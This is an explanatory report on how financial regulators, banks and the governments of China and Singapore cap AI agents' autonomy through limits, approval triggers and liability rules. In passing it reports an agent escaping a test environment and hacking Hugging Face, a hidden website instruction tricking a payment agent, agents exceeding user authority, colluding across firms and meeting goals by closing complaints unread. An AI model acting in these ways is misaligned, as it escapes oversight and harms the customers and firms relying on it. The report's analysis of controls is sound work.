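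The checks are less useful when the agent misunderstands what the customer wants. Suppose a customer asks an agent to sell enough stock to pay a $5,000 tax bill, and the agent sells shares the customer had asked it to keep. The order passes because its price and size are normal. An agent may also be able to email clients, transfer money or write new trading code. The firm needs separate rules for these actions because a position limit does not apply to them and canceling the agent's orders does not undo them.

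Agents are also harder to test. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that financial firms' controls assume a static algorithm that can be validated once, while agents adapt and behave in ways their designers did not specify. Many deployed models change only when the supplier updates them, rather than learning continuously as the paper describes, but an update can be just as much of a problem. Han notes that fixing the version of a supplier-hosted model does not preserve everything that affects its output. The firm could therefore be using a system that differs from the one it tested.

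ESMA's guidance partly addresses this by advising firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. A firm that buys an algorithm also remains fully responsible for it, but the firm can retest only after changes it knows about.

Kurshan and colleagues propose additional layers of automated oversight. Software running alongside each model would block harmful behavior within milliseconds, and the firm would run further checks across all its models. Regulators would use their own agents to look for suspicious patterns in anonymized data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the results. The regulators' layer would cover a gap in the current limits, since agents at different firms could learn to collude while each stayed within its own broker's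 limits. The proposal would require regulators to build and maintain complex AI systems.

A simpler option is to let a language model suggest trades while a conventional program places the orders. ESMA reports that some firms already use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then act on, often without human intervention. It asks firms to consider the risks of these signals when setting their limits. Under this arrangement the model can only suggest trades, but the program will still place a bad trade if it is within the limits.

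### What market regulators have said about AI agents

US and EU regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI agents. ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently list AI-based trading as a high-risk use, though the EU reviews the list every year.

In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, first addressed agents in its annual report for 2026. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA warned that agents may act without human validation and exceed the authority the user intended. In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert listed "trade execution agents" among the types that firms were beginning to explore. These agents analyze the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert said that the post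 created no new requirements and that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

Some members of Congress doubt that this is enough for ordinary investors. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned the SEC after the brokerage Robinhood introduced AI trading tools. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* describes a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins in which Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee raised concerns about investor protection, brokers' duties and the accountability of AI developers. The Market Access Rule does little for these investors because its financial limits protect the broker and the market. A customer's agent could lose all of the customer's $5,000 through a series of poor trades without reaching a limit.

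It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent commits what looks like deliberate misconduct. Securities fraud cases often depend on "scienter", meaning that a person intended to deceive or knew of the deception. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, considers an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. He asks what could replace scienter if an agent committed a financial crime that no person had intended.

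India may go further than the US and EU. Its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), consulted on principles for AI in June 2025. In August 2026, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that firms remain responsible for the AI tools they use (IANS, *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools*, 2026). In November, he announced that SEBI would soon issue detailed guidelines, including mandatory disclosures and a "human-in-the-loop" approach to critical decisions (IANS, *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets, focus on investor protection*, 2026).

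If SEBI counts each order as a critical decision and requires a person to approve it, the guidelines will in effect ban automatic execution. SEBI could also meet its stated aim of keeping critical decisions under human supervision by having a person approve the strategy and its limits, then watch the agent trade, much as RTS 6 already requires for conventional algorithms.

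## Bank supervision that tightens as consequences grow

Bank supervisors set few fixed limits on what an AI agent may do. A broker's software can check every stock order against the same few numbers, but no single number suits all the work a bank may give agents, such as assessing loans, answering customers, investigating fraud and moving money. US and international supervisors instead advise banks to restrict an agent more tightly as the possible harm from a mistake grows, and leave each bank to choose its own autonomy caps. In autumn 2026, several large US banks were much stricter with agents outside their control, blocking the AI agents that customers use to manage their accounts.

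### The OCC's framework for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks, and its examiners inspect how those banks manage risk. The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI.

The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites a recent executive order for the term. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is AI that far exceeds human ability, and it includes even a chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens. The framework is mainly about generative AI and agents, because separate OCC guidance covers older kinds of model.

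In June 2024, the OCC's acting head, Michael Hsu, had already compared banks' adoption of AI to the history of electronic trading, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). In both cases, the technology first supplies information for human decisions, then assists people as they act, and finally acts as an agent. Hsu urged banks to set clear controls between these phases, so that a bank would have to stop and check before giving the software more autonomy.

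The 2026 framework gives more weight to what the software could do wrong. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six "pillars": the system's purpose, its risk, the controls on it, human oversight, resilience when it fails, and assurance that the controls still work.

### Classifying an agent by its consequences

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could tighten as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Higher-consequence uses may warrant less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent testing. A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much deciding and acting has passed from people to software) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be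 riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Suppose the simple agent transfers $500 from savings whenever a customer's current account falls below $1,000. If a faulty update makes it read every balance as zero, it could move $500 for each of 20,000 customers, or $10 million in total, before anyone notices. The drafting model may make more mistakes, and stranger ones, but a bad memo has no effect until an employee relies on it.

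ExxonMobil's procedure starts from capability, so it would probably let the simple agent do only one limited task each time a person called it. The OCC framework has no such limit, so a bank could give the agent standing authority to move money, but the framework would lead the bank to treat that as a high-risk use.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that a bank may consider. They include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how the decision affects customers and finances, how sensitive the data is, how well the bank can explain the output, how much the agent is allowed to do, and which other systems depend on it. The bank may assess these factors before deploying an agent and again after any material change. The table applies some of them to four hypothetical agents.

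| Agent's task | Who takes the action | Likely harm from an error | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft internal memos | An employee | An employee relies on a false statement | Usually, if someone notices in time |
| Recommend loan terms | A loan officer | An applicant pays too much or is refused | Partly, by correcting the terms later |
| Freeze cards after suspected fraud | The agent | A customer cannot pay for something | Mostly, by unfreezing the card |
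| Send wire transfers | The agent | Money reaches the wrong person | Often not |

The third and fourth agents have the same autonomy, since neither waits for approval, but a bank has good reason to treat them differently. A wrongly frozen card is a nuisance that the customer can fix with a phone call, and waiting for an employee to approve the freeze could give a thief time to empty the account. With a wire transfer, a delay for approval usually does less harm than sending the money wrongly.

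The framework also suggests that a bank document each agent's permitted use. According to Morrison Foerster, the record may cover what the agent is and is not meant to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person may need to review its work or suspend it. A bank could turn much of this record into rules for a policy engine.

### Human controls and risk tiers

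The framework covers both humans in the loop and humans on the loop. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a human in the loop may approve outputs or actions, for example by checking a draft before sending it. A human on the loop must have the "authority and practical ability to intervene", so an employee who is allowed to stop an agent but sees its payments only the next morning does not qualify.

A bank may choose how to supervise an agent according to the potential consequences, the agent's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the volume of its work. A large volume is a reason for more oversight, because a repeated error does more harm, but it also makes it harder for people to review each action. If an agent sent 100,000 payments a day and each review took one minute, the bank would need about 208 employees working eight-hour days. Three employees could review the largest 1 percent,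 but the other 99,000 payments would need some other protection, such as a hard limit on their total value.

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank can then attach a standard set of controls to each tier instead of designing controls for every new agent. However, an agent can move between tiers without any change in the underlying model. An agent that drafts payment instructions becomes much riskier if an engineer connects it to the payment system, so the bank has to reclassify the agent whenever its permissions change.

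Several other components concern failures that a reviewer might miss. Monitoring may cover rare events as well as average performance, since an agent that handles 99.99 percent of payments correctly could still lose a large sum on one of the rest. The bank may also test whether it can suspend an agent and continue the agent's work by other means. For cybersecurity, it may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker could try to exploit. An attacker gains far less by taking over an agent that can only read one database than by taking over one that can also send money.

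### A framework that binds no bank

The OCC framework contains no enforceable standards or new regulatory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework uses "may" and "could" even when describing its main principle. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not decide separately how much AI risk they are willing to take.

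The Market Access Rule also lets each broker choose its own limits, but a broker must have limits and enforce them in software. A bank, however, could let an agent approve loans or send payments with no human involvement and not violate the OCC framework.

Using AI does not change a bank's existing legal obligations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. A bank whose agent refuses loans for reasons that nobody can reconstruct may be breaking the law, even if no rule required a person to make the decision. The OCC can also act against unsafe or unsound banking practices, whatever technology is involved.

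The framework may still affect how banks behave, because it shows them what examiners are likely to ask about. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners consider, including human oversight, testing and supplier management. A bank that expects examiners to ask why an agent can send wire transfers unattended has a reason to prepare an answer. But examiners are supposed to adapt their work to each bank's size, complexity and risk, so two banks with the same agent could face different questions and choose different caps.

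The OCC has reasons for this approach. It calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly as the technology changes. Detailed requirements could soon be out of date, and they might discourage uses the OCC considers valuable, such as detecting fraud. But a bank cannot violate the framework, however weak its controls, so examiners must find a problem under some other rule before they can require a change.

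### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, takes a similar approach but is more specific about human approval. Its guidance does not bind firms or governments either.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published for comment on 10 June, offers a "menu" of 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The first four cover a firm's overall governance of AI, the next six cover how it manages each use, and the last two cover cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The tenth is human oversight suited to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of the use. A large bank that relies on AI for a critical function may need stronger practices than a small firm that uses it to summarize documents.

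According to the draft, banks were by then quickly adopting AI in operations and risk management, for instance to detect fraud and process documents. They were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing areas, partly because they could not always explain its output.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. It strengthened its recommendations on agents after receiving comments on the draft and seeing growing interest from financial firms, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The final version calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

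A trigger is a condition that changes the agent's cap from "act autonomously" to "act with approval". A bank might let an agent refund card fees on its own but require approval if the refund exceeds $200, if the customer has already had two refunds that month, or if the money would go to a new account. Triggers concentrate reviewers' attention on a few cases, which may reduce automation bias. As with other limits, software outside the agent should apply the trigger, because an agent that has misunderstood a case may not recognize it as high risk.

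The FSB also removed its draft recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now advises firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees, which ExxonMobil also makes, has some practical value because banks already know how to give employees a job description, a manager and a spending limit.

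But these controls rely partly on employees' common sense. An employee told to reduce the number of unresolved complaints knows not to close them all unread. An agent might do so because it meets the stated goal. Many copies of the same agent can also make the same mistake at once, which a hundred employees probably wouldn't. A bank that relied on the comparison could therefore give an agent an employee's permissions without the extra limits it needs.

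The final guidance appeared three months after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Express Tribune lists the hack among the events that raised policymakers' concerns about AI systems bypassing safeguards.

### Agents that act for a bank's customers

A bank can test its own agents and limit their permissions, but it has much less control over an agent a customer uses. The customer may give the agent a password and ask it to pay bills or move savings. The bank did not choose the agent, cannot see its instructions and may be unable to tell it from the customer. The OCC framework covers such agents only briefly, as something a bank may include in its plans for handling failures.

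Several large US financial firms restricted AI agents' access to customer accounts in October 2026. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the policies of Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) adds Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab.

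| Firm | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | To protect customers' accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops protocols | To establish who is liable, and keep a person approving money that leaves an account |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents until its own protective tools are ready | Risk to clients and the bank, including "rogue agents" |
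| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | None reported |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | To control authentication and the customer's experience |

Some of these restrictions are stricter than others. Bank of America's stated aim is to keep a human in the loop, which would be compatible with an agent that prepares a transfer for the customer to approve. Citi prevents agents from logging in, but customers can give some outside providers read-only access to their account data. An agent that received this data could recommend a transfer, and the customer would then log in and make it. On the four-level scale, Citi's policy limits outside agents to "recommend".

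There is little public evidence that customers' agents have caused losses. Dunya News cites an Axios report that some agents attempted actions that seemed independent of users' instructions, but the report relied on unnamed sources. A person familiar with Morgan Stanley's policy said the bank had not seen any rogue agents. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said it was "not many". The restrictions therefore seem mainly precautionary.

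Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu describes a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that AI assistants could automatically move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 percent. The average US checking account pays 0.1 percent. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at that rate and $400 at 4 percent. Many people do not bother to move their money, but an agent could do it for them every day.

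JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. By the economist's estimate, paying 3 percent on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. Banks also use these deposits to fund loans, so a rapid outflow could affect borrowers as well as the banks' profits. US lenders have raised this concern with regulators, and it became more pressing when Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026.

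The safety concerns may be sincere, but a restriction designed only for safety would probably let customers approve a transfer their agent had prepared, as Bank of America's position implies. A ban on all outside agents also protects the bank from competition for deposits. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, though officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer can authorize an autonomous system and who is liable for its mistakes.

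The restrictions are hard to enforce when customers share their passwords, because an agent that logs in with the right password can look like the customer. A banking source cited by Dunya News says banks typically flag and block transactions made this way. However, a bank that relies on unusual behavior to detect agents will miss some and may occasionally block a real customer.

### How authentication limits unattended payment

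EU law limits unattended payments, though the rules don't mention AI. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and its technical standards, a bank must generally apply "strong customer authentication" when a customer makes an electronic payment. This requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

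For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and recipient. If a customer confirms a payment of €80 to a bookshop and someone changes the amount to €800, the authentication code becomes invalid. The hash in the pump company's payment system works similarly. An agent can fill the basket and prepare the payment, but the customer has to confirm it, so the rule in effect caps the agent at "act with approval".

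There are exceptions, and they determine how much an agent can pay unattended. A bank may skip authentication for:

- payments to recipients on a trusted list that the customer has confirmed;
- repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient, after the first one;
- online payments of up to €30, until they total €100 or number five since the last authentication; and
- some larger payments that the bank's analysis rates as low risk.

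The exception for small payments sets a hard limit on unattended spending. Before the customer must authenticate again, an agent can spend up to €100 if the bank counts the total, or make five payments worth up to €150 if the bank counts payments. The choice matters more for agents than for people. At the median agent payment of $0.007 that Srivastava and Paul measured, a limit of five payments would interrupt the agent after it spent less than four cents, while a €100 limit would allow more than 10,000 payments.

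A merchant can also collect payments itself, as with a subscription whose price varies. The customer authenticates when agreeing to the arrangement but not for each later charge. An agent that can place orders with that merchant could therefore trigger many payments under one approval. If the customer did not agree to an exact amount and the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected, they have eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund.

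Authentication shows that someone had the right credentials, but it doesn't show that the customer considered the payment. An agent that knows a customer's password and can read the text messages on their phone might be able to provide both kinds of proof. A fingerprint is harder to delegate, but a customer who is used to confirming an agent's purchases may touch the sensor without reading the amount.

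The US has no general equivalent of this requirement, so banks there largely decide when to ask for a second proof. Their policies on outside agents therefore matter more, because the law does not require customers to confirm each payment.

### Who bears the loss

In the US, a customer's protection depends on whether a transfer was "unauthorized" under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. If a thief uses a stolen debit card and the customer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, the customer loses at most $50. But a transfer generally does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it. Under the rule's official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

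Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank password and asks it to pay a $200 electricity bill, but the agent pays $2,000. If the rule treats the agent like a relative or colleague who borrowed the password, the customer bears the loss. The banking source in Dunya News similarly says that such transactions cannot be considered unauthorized if the customer shared the credentials.

However, Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A court might decide that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent was a tool and the customer made the transfer. In either case, the customer would probably bear the loss. They could try to recover it from the agent's supplier, but the supplier's terms of service may limit its liability.

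The law is less clear if a thief hides instructions on a website that make the agent send him $2,000. Regulation E protects customers who are tricked into revealing a password to a thief. Here the customer willingly gave the password to the agent, and the thief tricked the agent without learning the password. The customer can argue that the thief initiated the transfer without authority, while the bank can argue that it came from an agent the customer had authorized. This is one of the questions Bank of America would need to settle in its protocols.

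Regulation E does not cover companies. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, a business generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. A company that gives an accounts agent its banking credentials therefore has more reason than a consumer to set its own limits on the agent.

EU law places more of the loss on banks. A bank must refund an unauthorized payment, and if it did not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that skips authentication for an agent's small purchases therefore accepts the risk that some are unauthorized. But if a payment did pass authentication, a customer who was grossly negligent with their credentials can lose the full amount. A bank might argue that giving an agent both a password and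 access to text messages was grossly negligent.

PSD2 also allows a customer to consent to a series of payments in advance. If a customer tells an agent to "buy groceries when we run low" and it orders €300 of truffles, the bank may argue that the customer consented to the series, and the customer may argue that no reasonable person would have taken the instruction to include truffles. A consent that states the permitted shops, a maximum price and an expiry date would make such disputes less likely, and the bank's software could enforce those limits before the money left the account.

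## National rules for AI agents in China and Singapore

In 2026, China and Singapore each published national guidance on AI agents that covers every sector. China's ministries want a clear boundary between decisions only a user may make and those an agent may make, with stricter controls in sensitive sectors. Singapore advises each company to set its own limits on agents' autonomy and to check regularly that human approval works. Neither document contains penalties, so enforcement depends on other laws.

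### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the ministries for economic planning and industry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. Most of the 38 items promote agents, in 19 areas from scientific research to public tenders. The Opinions help carry out the "AI+" policy, which aims for over 70 percent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and broad permissions had also created risks, including privacy leaks and unauthorized actions.

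Item 6 deals with autonomy. It calls for clear boundaries between:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that need the user's authorization; and
- decisions that the agent may make alone.

The agent can at most recommend when only the user may decide, and it can act autonomously when it may decide alone. For decisions that need the user's authorization, the limit depends on how much the user can authorize at once. "Pay this electricity bill" approves a single action, while "pay all my electricity bills" lets the agent make every later payment automatically. The ministries do not say whether an authorization may be that broad.

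They also do not assign any particular decision to a class. Geopolitechs lists some decisions that developers and regulators will have to classify, such as ordering goods, deleting files, approving loans and controlling industrial equipment.

Even when an agent decides alone, the user keeps the right to know what it does and the final say over it. This probably means that the user can see what the agent is doing and can stop or overrule it, which puts the user on the loop. It cannot mean that the user must approve every action beforehand, because then the agent would decide nothing alone. Being on the loop is enough if the agent books the wrong restaurant table, but not if the user learns of a payment only after the money has gone. To give users the final say over irreversible actions, a developer would have to make the agent notify them and wait before acting, or require their authorization.

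The agent must also stay within what the user has authorized. The ministries call for built-in rules and guardrails to ensure this, and for traceable records of agents' behavior in important uses. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think fears of losing control of agents are overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. This argument assumes that these hard limits hold, but OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment before it hacked Hugging Face.

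### Stricter rules for sensitive sectors

Item 11 divides uses of agents by sector and potential impact. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulator will decide which uses to permit. They will also apply measures such as filing (registering an agent with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the ministries plan to rely on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

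This lets regulators set different caps within one sector. For example, a health regulator could let agents schedule surgery but not choose the treatment. China already forbids AI from writing prescriptions under separate rules.

The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but they name healthcare, transportation, media and public security as fields for mandatory standards. In both the Geopolitechs translation and Sinocism's, which prints the Chinese text alongside, the government is to "support the formulation" of these standards. The standards still had to be written, so a hospital cannot look up its obligations in the Opinions.

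### Whether the Opinions are binding

Commentators describe the document's legal status differently. Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing, testing and recalls. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts AI agents among the subjects of three "regulatory developments" that China introduced in July 2026. By contrast, Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the document "high-level opinions", and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines".

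The official text supports Trivium and Xinhua. The ministries issued it on 8 May, but it has no effective date, no penalties and no deadline for companies. Under many items, officials are to "explore", "support" or "encourage" something. Regulators are to impose filing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so they need a legal basis outside this text. The final part makes the ministries responsible for implementation, and the CAC official said they would next improve the supporting policies.

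The Opinions have therefore guided the government's own work since 8 May, but they do not themselves create duties that a company could be punished for breaking. A company can still break an existing law or a later standard that implements the Opinions.

China's binding AI rules are much more specific. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists several with their effective dates, including the generative AI regulation, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It also describes newer rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. These require providers to assess safety and report to the provincial cyberspace administration before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The Opinions contain no comparable requirements for agents.

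The July date may come from a later document. On 1 July, a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organizations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. More rules may follow, since China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI laws.

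### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA published a revised version on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented, and added another case study on 5 June.

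The framework asks companies to limit an agent's "action-space" (the actions its tools and permissions make possible) and its autonomy (how far it can decide what to do) before they deploy it. For example, an agent that diagnoses software faults might be able to search any file without approval but unable to change any. Another might be able to edit files and browse the web, but only with approval at each step.

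IMDA recommends limiting an agent's action-space by giving it only the tools and data it needs. An employee should not be able to give an agent more access than the employee has. A company can limit an agent's autonomy by making it follow a fixed procedure. The company should also prepare a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

IMDA prefers to enforce these limits with rules in software because an agent may bypass or forget its instructions, a risk IMDA warns of in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance. For instance, a fixed rule can cap a payment at $500, but a model is better at recognizing harmful text, which can take many forms.

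### Approval at checkpoints, and audits of the approvers

IMDA recommends human approval at "checkpoints" instead of at every step. Actions that need approval include high-stakes ones, such as final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. Unusual behavior, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, can also trigger a checkpoint. If the approver is unreachable, the software should refuse the action by default.

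IMDA also advises companies to keep approval requests short and state the risk, since long logs are hard to interpret. A reviewer may need to edit a complex plan before approving it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written justification.

The May version added ways to audit whether approval works. A company can track the override rate, or how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. A very low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything. The company can also track response times, since a reviewer who approves a 40-page contract in five seconds has not read it. A reviewer whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's may also need attention.

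The override rate is hard to interpret alone. If reviewers reject 20 of 10,000 payments, those may be the only 20 that were wrong, or 200 may have been wrong and the reviewers missed at least 180. A company can tell the difference only by independently checking a sample of the approved payments. IMDA does not set a target for either measure, and a reviewer who knows about them could game them by rejecting a few harmless requests or waiting before clicking.

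One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can limit an agent's payments without a checkpoint for each one. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that exceed it. Salaries and account numbers stay inside this hardware, so an attacker who deceives the agent cannot extract them. The director approves the limits but not the final amount, so the agent acts autonomously within them and could still overpay someone if the total stayed below the ceiling.

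### Tencent's CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy is a programming agent that engineers use at the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can write, test and deploy software, and its default settings depend on the risk of each action, according to IMDA's case study:

| Action | Default control |
|---|---|
| Read a file | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval that lasts for one session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval that lasts permanently for that project or command |
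| Request data over a network | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | "Allow", "ask" or "deny" rules, plus a check the first time a new tool server connects |

CodeBuddy needs the engineer's approval the first time it runs a command. If the engineer approves that command permanently, the agent's cap changes and it can run the command autonomously from then on. This reduces interruptions, but the engineer may later forget what they approved.

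Tencent tries to limit this risk by monitoring commands as they run. For example, an engineer might approve a command that downloads a page of documentation. If CodeBuddy later proposes a similar command that also writes an unexpected file, the software can prompt the engineer for approval again. This works only if the monitoring flags the difference as suspicious.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. For example, before backing up a database, it tells the engineer where it will save the copy and that the original will not change. The explanation helps the engineer make an informed decision, but an engineer who cannot read the command has to trust that the explanation is correct.

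Users and organizations can loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, such as a prototype with no access to live systems, or tighten them for projects that involve passwords or sensitive data. An engineer who finds the prompts annoying may therefore be able to raise the agent's cap. The case study gives no figures on how often engineers reject a command or approve a harmful one.

### GovTech's phased rollout

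Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) limited where its programming agents could work, then gradually expanded their use. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with less access to data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through MCP, a widely used standard for such connections.

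During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the May version. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to outside contractors. It also planned to allow approved outside tools one at a time, starting with the design program Figma.

GovTech found that frequent approval requests burdened users, so it let them run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where the agent can carry out some commands without asking. If the agent deletes a file there, the damage should not spread. This gives the agent more autonomy over a smaller range of actions, and it avoids relying on a tired developer to spot a dangerous command. The sandbox cannot protect systems outside it that the agent has permission to change.

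### Singapore considers stronger safeguards

In October 2026, Singapore's government began studying additional protections as AI systems became more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Existing guidelines would apply in the meantime (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). IMDA also released a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). On 4 November, senior minister of state Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

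### Who sets the cap and who can change it

| | China's Opinions | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cap? | Regulators in sensitive sectors; mainly companies and users elsewhere | The company that deploys the agent |
| Who can change it? | Regulators, through new rules and standards; users, by changing what they authorize | The company, after a review; users, where the company lets them set their own thresholds |
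| What happens after a breach? | No penalty in the Opinions; regulators may order a recall if another law allows it | No penalty in the framework; the company remains accountable under other laws |

HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's "top-down" approach with Singapore's "bottom-up" one. The "top-down" description is accurate for China's sensitive sectors, but for office software and entertainment, China also plans to rely largely on companies to assess themselves.

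The difference matters most when a company wants to give an agent more autonomy. Singapore's IMDA suggests a full governance review first, but the company conducts that review itself and benefits from the labor the agent saves. In a sensitive sector in China, the company would also need the regulator to permit the new use, which could prevent a reckless change or delay a useful one.

### An agent pays a hospital bill

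Suppose a patient gets a $900 hospital bill that includes $300 for a scan she never had. She asks an AI agent to deal with it.

In China, the ministries explicitly encourage agents to help with bill payment, so the Opinions do not ban execution. The payment fits best among the decisions that need the user's authorization. If the agent asks her first and points out the scan, she can refuse to pay for it. But if she has told the agent to pay all medical bills under $1,000, its developer might treat each payment as the agent's own decision. The agent could then pay the full $900 before she could exercise her right to a final say.

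The Opinions can be read as treating the agent as either an ordinary consumer app or a healthcare or financial service, and the regulators' role depends on which reading they adopt. If they see it as a consumer app, the developer may only have to do a self-assessment, but if they see it as a healthcare or financial service, they could require filing and testing or prohibit this use.

In Singapore, a company that offers such an agent would decide when the agent must ask for approval. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes agents that need it only above a predefined amount. With a threshold of $1,000, the agent would pay the $900 without asking. The company could let the patient choose a lower threshold and have its software restrict payments to the hospital's verified account. Even with both measures, the $300 charge would remain unless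 the agent or the patient noticed it.

The company would also have to control what the agent discloses. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need. An agent paying a hospital could similarly send a patient's diagnosis to a payment company that needs only the invoice number.

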